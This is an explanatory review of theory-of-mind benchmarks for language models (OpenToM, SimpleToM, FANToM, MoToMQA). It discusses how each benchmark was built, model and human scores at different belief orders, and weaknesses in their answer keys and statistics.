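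In one story, Sam loves rubber ducks, but Amy thinks he hates them. Both notice a duck in a bucket. Amy is considerate and wants to spare Sam the sight of it, so she moves it to her own backpack. She doesn't know that Sam is watching.

Amy is mistaken about Sam's tastes, so her kind intention leads to an act that Sam will probably resent. This guards against a shortcut, because if considerate people always did welcome things, a model could predict the observer's reaction from the mover's personality alone.

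GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 596 stories this way, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 100 longer ones from existing plots. With 23 questions for each of the 696 stories, the total is 16,008. The questions are of three types:

- Location questions ask whether a character thinks the object is still where it started (coarse), or exactly where he or she thinks it is (fine).
- Multi-hop questions add a consequence. They ask whether a container has become fuller, or whether the object has become easier or harder for someone to get at. Sam should find the duck less accessible, because people don't take things from other people's backpacks without permission.
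- Attitude questions ask how the observer would feel about the move if he or she saw it: positive, negative or neutral. There is one for each story, and it is always first-order.

Location and multi-hop questions also come in second-order versions, such as whether Sam thinks Amy thinks the duck is still in the bucket.

### First order against second order in OpenToM

Xu and colleagues report macro-averaged F1 instead of accuracy because some answers are much more common than others. For each possible answer, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it is correct. The macro average counts rare answers as much as common ones, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives first-order and then second-order scores with direct prompting. The bottom row shows agreement among three human annotators, which Xu and colleagues treat as human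 performance.

| Respondent | Coarse location | Fine location | Multi-hop | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.29 / 0.46 | 0.40 / 0.25 | 0.32 / 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.39 / 0.36 | 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.41 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.22 | 0.50 / 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.51 / 0.29 | 0.40 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.47 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.44 / 0.32 | 0.52 / 0.29 | 0.47 / 0.33 | 0.41 |
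| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 / 0.44 | 0.51 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Random guessing | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Second-order scores are lower than first-order scores in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception is the smallest model on coarse location. Larger Llama-2 models did not do consistently better. The drop from first to second order is largest on fine location, where most models' scores fell by around half. GPT-4 Turbo's score barely drops on multi-hop questions.

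The coarse location scores are poor evidence about depth, because only Mixtral and GPT-4 Turbo beat random guessing on the first-order questions and no model did on the second-order ones. Always giving the more common answer would score 0.42 on first-order and 0.38 on second-order questions, and several models scored close to that. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.94 on first-order and 0.83 on second-order coarse questions, so some gap remained even when it was clearly doing the task. Its fine location scores fell slightly, to 0.45 on first-order and 0.19 on second-order questions.

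The mix of questions also raises the first-order score. Amy moved the duck herself, so she cannot be wrong about where it is, and a model can answer any first-order location question about her by reporting the facts. Only questions about Sam can involve a false belief. On first-order coarse questions, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.46 higher for movers than for observers, and Llama-2 70B scored 0.71 higher. The first-order average combines both roles, so it includes questions that don't test false beliefs, like the version of the Sally-Anne story where Sally stays.

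A model can answer half of the second-order questions by tracking only one character's belief. Where Sam thinks Amy thinks the duck is always matches where Sam himself thinks it is. If he saw Amy move it, he thinks she thinks it is in her backpack. If he missed the move, he assumes she thinks it is in the bucket, as he does. The reverse question, where Amy thinks Sam thinks the duck is, requires tracking both people, because Sam may have watched in secret. On second-order fine location questions, all five models that Xu and colleagues compared by role did worse when the question was about the mover's view of the observer, with GPT-3.5 Turbo scoring 0.33 lower.

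Some models also contradicted themselves, for example by answering that Sam thinks the duck has left the bucket and then that he thinks it is in the bucket. Xu and colleagues found these contradictions more often on second-order questions than on first-order ones.

### Reading feelings off a personality

GPT-4 Turbo was furthest from the annotators on fine location, but Xu and colleagues put more weight on attitude, where it scored 0.54 and no prompting method brought any model near the annotators' 0.86. They trace many of the errors to inferring the attitude from the mover's personality, the shortcut that Amy's mistake was meant to block. With direct prompting, whenever GPT-4 Turbo misread a positive attitude as negative, the mover was inconsiderate or negativistic, and whenever it misread a neutral attitude as positive, the mover was considerate.

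Some of these percentages are stronger evidence than others. When GPT-4 Turbo mistook a neutral attitude for a negative one, the mover had an unpleasant personality in 80% of cases. But two of the three personalities are unpleasant, so if all three are equally common, the figure would be about 67% even if personality had no effect on the model's errors. The errors that matched the mover's personality every time are better evidence, particularly those involving considerate movers, since only about a third of movers would be considerate.

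Attitude questions also test something other than belief tracking. They ask how the observer would feel about seeing the move, so it doesn't matter whether the observer actually saw it. A model has to ignore the mover's private intentions and judge whether a person would mind the move.

### Stating a belief and using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2026) is a benchmark built around the gap that had already appeared in BigToM's action questions. Each story has two sentences. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The three questions are whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

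The stories avoid words such as "see" and "notice", so a model has to infer that nobody can see through a Pringles can. The 1,147 stories cover ten kinds of situation, including second-hand sales, locked phones and medical products. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them. Guessing would score 50% on every question.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
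|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview (reasoning model) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning model) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 is the newest of the 21 models and a generation older than GPT-6 Sol, which You and colleagues tested on Hi-ToM. It almost always correctly answered that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but in more than a third of the stories it predicted that someone like her would act as if she did.

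These numbers may overstate the gap, because SimpleToM has no true-belief control. The main character is always unaware, so the correct answer to the mental-state question is always "no". The character's action is always sensible given what they know, so the correct answer to the judgement question is always that it was reasonable. A model that leans towards negative answers would score high on mental states and low on judgement without tracking what the character knows. The smallest model tested, Llama-3.2 1B, scored 91.8% on mental states while the 3B version scored 62.1%, which is hard to explain by better understanding.

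The behaviour question doesn't have this problem, since both options are actions. GPT-5's fall from 98.5% to 64.4% is therefore better evidence of a gap than its fall to 40%. "Reasonable" is also ambiguous, because buying mouldy chips is a bad idea given the facts but a good one given what Mary knows. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than the models.

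They also tried to close the gap without retraining the models. In one method, they added the model's answer about the character's awareness to the prompt before asking the next question. The table compares this reminder with chain-of-thought prompting.

| Model | Behaviour: direct / reminder / chain-of-thought | Judgement: direct / reminder / chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5 / 82.8 / 62.8 | 15.3 / 42.2 / 39.2 |
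| Llama-3.1 405B | 58.2 / 89.5 / 57.2 | 10.0 / 25.8 / 35.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 / 96.9 / 77.2 | 24.9 / 84.1 / 39.4 |

A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had little effect. A reminder of the belief helped far more, raising Claude's score on judgement from 24.9% to 84.1%, which suggests that a habit of answering negatively was not its only problem. Claude could usually draw the right conclusion when the question stated the belief. Its errors came mostly from failing to consider the belief when the question did not mention it.

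GPT-4o's written reasoning shows how this can happen. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o listed the facts step by step, noted that offering to help would put the neighbour at risk of a bite, and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning did not address whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

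### Whether the missing step can be recovered

The October 2026 study *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* examined whether models lack the ability to infer an action from a belief, or have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it under ordinary prompting. The researchers tested three open models with 7B to 20B parameters on SimpleToM and three other benchmarks, including OpenToM. They tried adding reminders and worked examples to the prompt. They also tried briefly training a small set of added weights on answered questions before each new question, then resetting them.

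On SimpleToM, Llama-3.1 8B recognised mental states 99.4% of the time and predicted behaviour correctly 28.9% of the time. Its behaviour score changed as follows:

| Help given to Llama-3.1 8B | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Brief training | 37.1% |
| Reminder | 63.2% |
| Worked example | 66.0% |
| Reminder and brief training | 69.7% |

Most of the gain came from the reminder, which does not change the model's weights. This favours the second explanation, at least for predicting behaviour in short stories. Judgement scores were less responsive. The worked example that raised Llama's behaviour score lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, started at 3.1% on judgement and reached 42.2% with examples from other kinds of situation. According to the study, this comparison does not rule out that the model learned which answer tends to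 be right, a serious possibility when the right answer never changes.

Gu and colleagues had measured the same Llama model at 88.1% on mental states, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement. The October study chose the answer option the model rated most probable, which may account for the difference. A stronger lean towards negative answers would produce both the October study's higher mental-state score and its lower judgement score. The 70-point gap for this model is therefore partly due to how the researchers extracted its answers.

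The gap between stating a mental state and using one nearly disappeared on OpenToM, where it ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points. But the study used attitude questions to test stating a mental state and first-order multi-hop questions to test using one. Attitude questions are among the hardest in OpenToM and themselves require considerable judgement, so the small difference is weak evidence that the gap is absent.

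DynToM, a benchmark about mental states that change from scene to scene, is a better test of the missing step. The researchers gave the models a table of the correct mental states and asked them to reason from it. Overall accuracy was still only 42.2% for Qwen-2.5 7B, 22.0% for Llama and 14.5% for GPT-oss. A reminder can supply a missing belief, but on these questions the models also often failed to reason correctly from the beliefs they were given.

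### How far to trust the answer keys

In a survey, 200 participants rated Gandhi and colleagues' model-written stories as easier to understand and less ambiguous in their answers than stories written by researchers, and much more so than crowdsourced stories. However, the participants rated only forward belief items, which are the simplest in BigToM.

Some stories make little sense even though they read smoothly. In one example, a dense fog rolls in over the mountain trail that Rashid is climbing, and he does not notice it. Gu and colleagues point to another in which a teacher using a projector fails to notice a power cut. The answer key is right if the reader accepts that the character noticed nothing, but a model that reasons sensibly about fog may be marked wrong. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the tests contain common-sense errors, so GPT-4's 97% on forward belief is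 about as high as the benchmark can usefully measure.

The answer key is less reliable for backward belief questions. In another printed example, a neighbour replaces Azola's parcel, which contains a book, with one that contains a scarf, and Azola then retrieves the original parcel. According to the key, she believes "the package" contains a scarf. This is correct if "the package" means the one now on her doorstep, but if it means the one in her hands, the correct answer is the book. Human participants disagree with the key on 18% to 28% of such questions, and some of those disagreements may be due to errors in the key.

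OpenToM had graduate student annotators answer the coarse location, accessibility and attitude questions, and derived the remaining answers by rule. The annotators agreed almost perfectly about locations, but their agreement was only 0.86 on first-order multi-hop questions and 0.77 on second-order ones. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.84 and 0.76 on these questions, so it matched the answer key about as well as the annotators matched each other. Higher scores on these questions would therefore be hard to interpret.

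SimpleToM had the strictest check. Four language models drafted 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only the fewer than a third that three trained annotators all judged valid in every respect. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it takes a lot of human work and favours stories whose answers are obvious to people.

Scripted stories avoid this work, but their answers are certain only if we accept the assumptions built into the program. Xu and colleagues cite a ToMi story in which Oliver enters a room, the stockings are in a drawer, and he leaves before Logan moves them. The answer key is correct only if Oliver saw the stockings, which the story never establishes, and could not see the move from the next room. OpenToM's plots specify who witnessed what, so a model-written story can have a clearer answer than a scripted one in this respect.

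Model-written stories are therefore harder to verify mainly for questions about what someone would do, feel or find reasonable, and a script can't generate those questions. For questions about where a character thinks an object is, OpenToM's annotators agreed at 0.99 even at the second order. None of these three benchmarks contains questions beyond the second order.

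## FANToM: who knows what in a conversation

Readers of a BigToM story are told whether Mei notices the octopus, but a listener in a real conversation has to work out who knows what from who was there at the time. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests this with 256 group conversations and about 10,000 questions. Like OpenToM's, its belief questions go no higher than second order. Its new feature is several differently worded questions about each piece of information, which let a researcher check whether a model's answers are consistent.

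Kim (2023), in *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?*, gives two reasons for testing models with conversations instead of stories. A story's narrator can reveal the answer with a sentence such as "Carlos did not see this", and the famous psychological tests are probably in the models' training data.

### How a participant misses something

The conversations are small talk between people who have just met, on topics such as pets or retirement. A script decides who is present, and language models do the writing:

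1. Two or three people start talking. Up to five can take part at once.
2. The script picks someone to leave and gives one of 64 reasons, such as a coffee break or an expiring parking meter. The others carry on with a new subtopic.
3. Someone comes back. The prompt instructs the model writing the dialogue, OpenAI's davinci-003, not to mention details of what the others said earlier.
4. GPT-4 lists what the others said before the return and did not mention after it, and turns this into factual questions. It answers each question twice, once from the part that the returning person missed and once from the part that he or she heard.

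In one conversation, Kailey goes to get a coffee. While she is away, Linda, David and Sally talk about Linda's golden retriever. Kailey comes back, and nobody mentions the breed again. These are some of the questions:

| Question | Format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: what breed is Linda's dog? | free-form | golden retriever |
| Belief: what breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | free-form, and a choice of two options | Kailey does not know the breed |
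| Answerability: who knows the correct answer to the fact question? | list | Linda, David, Sally |
| Answerability: does David know the correct answer? | yes/no, repeated for each person | yes |
| Information access: who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | list | Linda, David, Sally |
| Information access: does Sally know it? | yes/no, repeated for each person | yes |

The information-access questions state the breed, so the respondent only has to work out who heard it. For the answerability questions, the respondent has to find the breed first.

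In the multiple-choice belief question, the wrong option is that Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever. Kim and colleagues deliberately gave the wrong options more words in common with the conversation than the right ones, so a model that only matches words will choose wrongly. The dialogue can also make a wrong option seem more plausible. In a conversation about retirement, Hazel mentions her index funds before Alec comes back. Alec later says he may buy index funds himself, so the part he heard also mentions index funds, but nobody in that part connects them with Hazel.

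Kailey lacks information about the dog, whereas Sally is mistaken about her marble. A model could correctly answer the question about Kailey's belief by always choosing "does not know" when that is an option, without tracking who was present. This strategy would fail on the list questions, where the model has to name the people who do know.

### The All score and "illusory" theory of mind

Every question about the dog depends on who heard Linda talk about it. If a model correctly answers that Kailey doesn't know the breed but then puts her on the list of people who do, its first answer probably didn't come from keeping track of the conversation. Kim and colleagues use the term "illusory theory of mind" for cases where a model answers some forms of a question correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning.

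Under FANToM's All score, a set of questions counts as correct only if the model gets the multiple-choice belief question, both kinds of list question and all the yes/no questions right. A stricter version, All*, adds the free-form belief question. Like joint accuracy in Hi-ToM, the All score can't be higher than the score on the hardest part.

The table gives results from 2023 for short conversations, which include only the part around a person's absence and return. The yes/no columns show F1 scores, and the others show percentages of correct answers.

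| Respondent | All | Belief, choice | Belief, free-form | Answerability, list / yes-no | Information access, list / yes-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.5 | 93.8 | not asked | 90.6 / not asked | 90.6 / not asked |
| GPT-4, direct | 12.3 | 73.3 | 65.3 | 37.8 / 85.9 | 36.4 / 90.3 |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought | 26.6 | 80.6 | 66.7 | 51.1 / 88.5 | 63.6 / 92.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, direct | 0.1 | 53.5 | 26.2 | 40.0 / 64.2 | 43.9 / 73.2 |
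| Llama-2 Chat 70B, direct | 0.3 | 38.4 | 17.8 | 25.3 / 61.4 | 17.1 / 80.4 |

GPT-4 had the best All score with direct prompting, 12.3, in tests from June 2023. When Kim and colleagues retested the version of GPT-4 with the same name in October, it scored 4.1. Giving the model the whole conversation lowered the June score from 12.3 to 4.5.

GPT-4 did much better when it judged people one at a time than when it had to list them. Part of that gap is expected, because a list is right only if every person is classified correctly, and the benchmark has about 3.8 yes/no questions for each list. If we treat the F1 score as accuracy and assume independent errors, a model that is right about each person 86% of the time should get $0.86^{3.8}$, or 56%, of the answerability lists right. GPT-4 got 37.8%. For information access, the same calculation gives 68%, but GPT-4 got 36.4%. These shortfalls are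 better evidence of inconsistency than the raw gap, because GPT-4's errors on the yes/no questions don't explain them.

GPT-4's answers to the answerability and information-access questions about the same person agreed only 66.8% of the time.

Kim and colleagues describe the list questions as prerequisites for the belief question, which seems too strong. To say what Kailey thinks, a model only needs to know whether Kailey heard about the dog, while the list also requires the right answer for David and Sally. A model can therefore get the belief question right and the list wrong without having guessed about Kailey, so it is less strange than the description suggests that models do worse on the lists.

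Models that understood the conversation better didn't always answer belief questions better. An earlier version of GPT-4, from March 2023, had the highest score on the fact questions but got only 29.3% of the free-form belief questions right. Kim and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to repeat the fact when asked what somebody believes about it. *XToM* (2025), which tested models on a multilingual version of FANToM, also found many cases where a model got the fact right but the belief wrong.

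### How good are people at this?

The human baseline comes from 11 computer science students who answered 32 sets of questions, with one student per set. Their All score of 87.5% means they got 28 sets right. With so few sets, the true figure could plausibly be from about 72% to 95%.

The students also had an easier version of the test. Kim and colleagues left out the yes/no questions because they thought these would be redundant for someone who had already made the lists. Models had to answer nearly eight of these questions per set as well, and a single mistake meant failing the set. Leaving them out may make little difference for a person who reasons consistently, but people also make careless mistakes, so eight more questions would probably have lowered the students' score a little.

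### Second-order questions were not harder

Kim and colleagues divide the second-order questions into two kinds. A cyclic question returns to the person it started with, as in "What does Linda think about Kailey's belief on the breed of Linda's dog?" An acyclic question brings in a third person, as in "What does David think about Kailey's belief on the breed of Linda's dog?" The table gives the percentage of correct answers with direct prompting. The figures match the free-form scores above.

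| Model | First-order | Second-order, cyclic | Second-order, acyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June) | 63.8 | 66.3 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4 (October) | 49.1 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.2 | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| davinci-003 | 15.4 | 23.2 | 15.6 |
| Llama-2 Chat 70B | 15.0 | 21.0 | 20.1 |
| Falcon Instruct 40B | 39.3 | 42.6 | 39.6 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 22.0 | 35.5 | 25.1 |

All of these models did better on second-order questions than on first-order ones, the opposite of the pattern in OpenToM. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3.5 Turbo and davinci-003 did better on first-order questions, but the other models did not.

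The dog example suggests why the extra layer lowers accuracy so little. Linda and David were both there when Kailey left and when she came back, so they know that she missed the discussion. David is therefore right about what Kailey believes, and a respondent can ignore him. The longer question also mentions "Kailey's belief", which may make a model less likely to answer with the fact instead. Either way, the result is weak evidence that models handle two layers of belief as well as one.

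Kim and colleagues report that cyclic questions are easier because there are fewer people to track. The questions are easier for Mistral, davinci-003 and, by a small margin, Falcon. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2, the difference is less than a point in either direction.

### Scores since 2023

In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 64 of FANToM's short conversations. GPT-4o got every question right in 11.1% of cases with direct prompting, close to GPT-4's score two years earlier, and in 40.7% with chain-of-thought prompting. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 37.9%, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored no higher than 1.9%.

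The best result, 54.7%, came from GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting and a method called thought-tracing. Thought-tracing goes through the conversation step by step, infers what one person perceived at each step, and keeps several weighted guesses about what that person thinks. With thought-tracing alone, GPT-4o scored 41.5%, and removing the inference about perception lowered that score by 17 points. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in working out who heard what.

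In 2026, a researcher posted results on the forum LessWrong from rerunning FANToM with newer models. GPT-5.5 had the highest All score, 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60%. The models were still best at the multiple-choice belief questions and scored clearly below people on answerability and information access.

These scores are much higher than GPT-4's 12.3, but the two tests differ in several ways:

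- The rerun used 174 of 870 sets, chosen to preserve the mix of accessible and inaccessible information, types of belief question and conversation lengths. The sampling error on GPT-5.5's score is about 3.6 points, so the ranking of the four models means little. The 2023 paper counts 703 fact questions, so the two tests may not have used the same version of the data.
- GPT-5.4-nano, a small language model, graded the answers. In 2023 a program searched for words such as "yes" and "knows", and compared free-form answers with the two prepared ones by a numerical measure of similarity. A language model can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, so some of the gain may come from fairer grading.
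- The post describes its All score as requiring every variant of the question. If this includes the free-form question, it is stricter than the score behind the figures of 12.3 and 87.5.
- The post compares the new models with GPT-4 under direct prompting. If they reasoned before answering, GPT-4's 26.6 with chain-of-thought prompting would be the better comparison.
- The conversations and answers have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training.

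These differences are unlikely to explain a rise of 40 to 55 points, so the models have very likely improved. The gap between models and people is harder to judge. Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the 20 points between GPT-5.5 and the students, but the students had fewer questions to answer. A search in October 2026 found no peer-reviewed All score for any model released in 2026.

How good other recent results look depends on the measure. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) reports that models with an added reasoning method reach up to 97.5% on 324 belief questions, scored separately. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports 80.0% on multiple-choice questions and compares this with 87.5% for people, but that figure is the students' All score. The students got between 91% and 94% when questions were scored separately, so the gap is wider than 7.5 points.

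*ABACUS* (2026) used its own stricter measure. It paired questions about the same person so that the two knowledge questions had opposite answers, because the person knew one thing but not the other. A model that always answers "does not know" gets none of these pairs right. The reasoning model Kimi got 50% of the information-access pairs, 52% of the answerability pairs and 70% of the belief pairs right. It got all six answers right in only 35% of cases. So a model can score high on separate belief questions and still often give contradictory answers about who knows what.

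### What the newer models get wrong

One error in the rerun is to assume that latecomers know what was said before they joined. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador changed his priorities. Nathaniel joins afterwards and talks about his own experience. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel knew Josue's story, on the grounds that Josue had shared it with the group. *Mind the Perspective* describes the same error in its own tests, where a person who arrives for the end of a discussion is assumed to have heard all of it.

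Models also make the opposite error, leaving people out unless the text makes their knowledge explicit. In one conversation, Cheyenne, Jada and Cash are talking about support networks when Tatianna joins and explains how she has used her own difficulties to help others. Jada replies that this is turning a challenge into an opportunity. Cash heard both of them, but GPT-5.5 did not update its account of his beliefs without a more explicit statement. According to the post, models repeatedly left people off lists for this reason.

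In 2023, models more often listed uninformed people than left out informed ones. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced the first error and increased the second for most models. The newer models' caution could continue this trend if they reasoned at length before answering, but the rerun didn't test that.

### When the answer key is disputable

Some failures may come from how the benchmark words its questions. Wagner and colleagues point out that a question about what someone believes can be confusing when the intended answer is that the person has no belief about it. For example, "What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is?" invites the respondent to name a breed. They also question some of the order labels. A question about what one person believes about how another deals with a challenge is labeled first-order, although dealing with a challenge arguably involves intentions too.

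The opposite problem occurs in a conversation about exercise. Anna explains that she got through hard workouts by remembering why she wanted to get fit. Gina then comes back and hears Anna say that upbeat songs get her going. According to the answer key, Gina now believes that Anna motivated herself with music, but Gina could just as well have no opinion about how Anna got through those workouts. The multiple-choice version doesn't offer that answer. In the free-form version it would be a sensible response, but its grade under the 2023 method would depend on which of the two prepared answers it resembled.

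A more serious case appeared in the rerun. Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there, and then she leaves. Later Nina arrives and says that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is what Collin believes about Nina's knowledge of the tradition. According to the answer key, he believes she doesn't know about it, because Nina wasn't there. The model answered that he believes she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

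The model's answer is at least as good as the key's. If Collin thinks he is talking to Elena, he should expect her to remember the tradition. The key is based on what Nina heard and ignores Collin's mistake about who she is, even though the test is about false beliefs. The mix-up was probably an error by the model that wrote the dialogue. Kim and colleagues had three workers check every conversation and removed about 8.6% of the question sets because of errors, but missed this one.

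A commenter on the post argued that such failures need a different explanation. The benchmark's answer key depends on who had access to the information, while a model may be responding to confusion about who is who. If so, a "wrong" answer can come from consistent reasoning about a different set of participants. The author agreed and suggested that future tests examine a model's reasoning as well as its answer. This explanation fits Collin's case well, but not Josue's. Nothing in the post suggests that anyone mistook Nathaniel for somebody else, yet Claude still credited him with knowing a story he hadn't heard.

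Nobody has published a count of the disputable answer keys. Even a few would matter for the All score, because a model must match every key in a set to get credit for it. With about a dozen questions per set, if 1% of the keys were wrong and the errors were independent, about 11% of the sets would contain at least one wrong key, and a model that reasoned perfectly would score about 89%.

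## Questions up to the sixth order and how people do on them

GPT-4's accuracy on Hi-ToM fell to just above 20% on questions with four nested beliefs. On MoToMQA, a benchmark that Street and colleagues wrote by hand, GPT-4 correctly judged 82% of the statements with four nested mental states and 93% of those with five. Adults correctly judged 82% of the statements with five, so Street and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 exceeds adult performance at that depth. GPT-4's MoToMQA scores seem to contradict a steady fall in accuracy as depth increases.

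### Seven stories and 140 statements

Each of MoToMQA's seven stories is about 200 words long and has three to five characters in a situation such as an affair, a death or competition at work. Respondents judge 20 statements about each story as true or false. Ten of these concern mental states, with one true and one false statement at each level from 2 to 6. A statement's level, as MoToMQA counts it, is one higher than its order.

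The other ten statements are about facts. Each contains two to six simple propositions, to match the mental-state statements at levels 2 to 6, and a respondent only has to remember the story to judge it. If a respondent misjudges the mental-state statements, their answers to the factual ones help show whether the story and the long sentences were too hard.

Street and colleagues first tested the stories on 1,440 people, who did badly on 17 statements. The researchers found an ambiguity in 15 of these and reworded 14 statements and one story. The rewording makes the answer key more reliable, but it may also inflate the adults' scores relative to the models', because nobody searched in the same way for statements that confused the models. One of the two statements the researchers left unchanged was at level 4, where GPT-4 later had its lowest score.

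The stories were withheld from the 2024 preprint, but the journal version of January 2026 includes them in its supplement. Models trained since then may have had them in their training data.

### How people and models gave their answers

The main study had 29,259 participants in the UK, all with English as a first language. Each read one story and judged one statement, so nobody could learn from earlier questions. The study varied whether participants could still see the story while answering and whether the question offered "true" or "false" first. This gave four conditions for each of the 140 statements, with about 52 participants in each.

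The researchers then recorded one answer for each group of about 52 adults, the one that more than half had chosen. The adults' scores are therefore majority-vote scores, which can be much higher than individual scores. If 52 people each have a 65% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A model that matches the majority probably does better than the average participant.

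For the models, the researchers compared the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word, adding up three ways of capitalising each. If $x_i$ are a model's raw scores for the forms of "true" and $y_j$ its raw scores for the forms of "false", then

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{\sum_i e^{x_i}}{\sum_i e^{x_i} + \sum_j e^{y_j}},$$

and the answer counts as "true" if this is above 50%. The models wrote no reasoning first, so this is a form of direct prompting. Each model judged every statement four times, with two wordings of the prompt and both orders of "true" and "false". The method ruled out Google's Gemini, whose interface did not provide the probabilities, and the journal version still covers only the five models tested in 2023 and early 2024.

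### Accuracy by level

The table gives the percentage of mental-state statements that each respondent judged correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Level (order) | LaMDA | PaLM | Flan-PaLM | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Adults, by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first) | 50 | 64 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 (second) | 50 | 55 | 95 | 52 | 95 | 93 |
| 4 (third) | 50 | 59 | 79 | 57 | 73 | 82 |
| 5 (fourth) | 50 | 61 | 77 | 59 | 82 | 98 |
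| 6 (fifth) | 50 | 57 | 71 | 41 | 93 | 82 |
| All | 50 | 59 | 84 | 52 | 89 | 90 |

Street and colleagues report 55% accuracy for LaMDA at level 6, but this must be an error. LaMDA always answered "true", and half of the statements are true, so its accuracy should be 50%.

GPT-4 and the adults differed significantly only at level 5, where the adults scored 98% and GPT-4 scored 82% (p = 0.012). The abstract presents GPT-4's lead at level 6 as a finding, but that lead was not significant. Over all levels, GPT-4 and the adults did not differ significantly, while the adults did better than Flan-PaLM (p = 0.017). GPT-3.5 did no better than chance.

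GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% at level 3 to 73% at level 4 (p = 0.002), then recovered to 93% by level 6 (p = 0.006 compared with level 4). The adults' accuracy rose from 82% at level 4 to 98% at level 5 (p = 0.004). Street and colleagues suggest that people may switch to a different mental process at level 5, and that GPT-4 may have learned the same pattern from human writing.

These p-values treat the 56 answers at each level as independent, but the answers come from only 14 statements, each judged under four conditions. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed with the wording of the prompt, so the repeats add little information. If they added none, the test statistic for GPT-4's rise from level 4 to level 6 would halve, from 2.77 to 1.38, and the p-value would be about 0.17. The adults' rise at level 5 would be about as uncertain. GPT-4's lead over the adults at level 6 is six answers out of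 56, equivalent to one and a half statements.

A few hard statements at level 4 could therefore explain why both GPT-4 and the adults did worse there. Street and colleagues checked those statements and found nothing unusual. They also note that Flan-PaLM did not recover after level 4, as it might have if the statements had caused the drop. But Flan-PaLM's scores at levels 4 and 6 differ by only four answers, too few to tell whether the statements were the cause. MoToMQA shows no further decline for GPT-4 beyond level 4, but it has too few statements to establish that GPT-4 improves.

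### Size and fine-tuning

Street and colleagues attribute the differences between models to a combination of size and fine-tuning, which is further training after the main training, in this case on following instructions. They propose that a model acquires the potential for higher-order theory of mind somewhere between 175B and 540B parameters, but needs fine-tuning to realise it.

| Model | Size | Fine-tuned | Mental states | Facts |
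|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 35B | no | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175B | yes | 52.5 | 62.9 |
| PaLM | 540B | no | 59.3 | 59.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | 540B | yes | 84.3 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed, estimated at 1,700B | yes | 88.6 | 94.3 |

The scores fit this explanation, because only the models that were both large and fine-tuned did well. However, no two of these models differ only in size. GPT-3.5 is smaller than Flan-PaLM, but it also comes from a different company and was trained and fine-tuned differently. GPT-4 had further training on human preferences and was the only one of the five trained on images as well as text. Any of these differences could produce what looks like an effect of size. Street and colleagues say that testing the idea would require more models with published sizes and training methods.

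The only clean comparison is between PaLM and Flan-PaLM, which differ only in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the score on mental-state questions by 25 points, but it raised the score on factual questions by 34, so it may mainly have taught the model to answer true/false questions. PaLM answered "true" 73% of the time when that option came first and 47% when it came second, and GPT-3.5 showed the same bias. Both models could barely do the task at any level, so their flat scores across levels don't show that depth has no effect on them.

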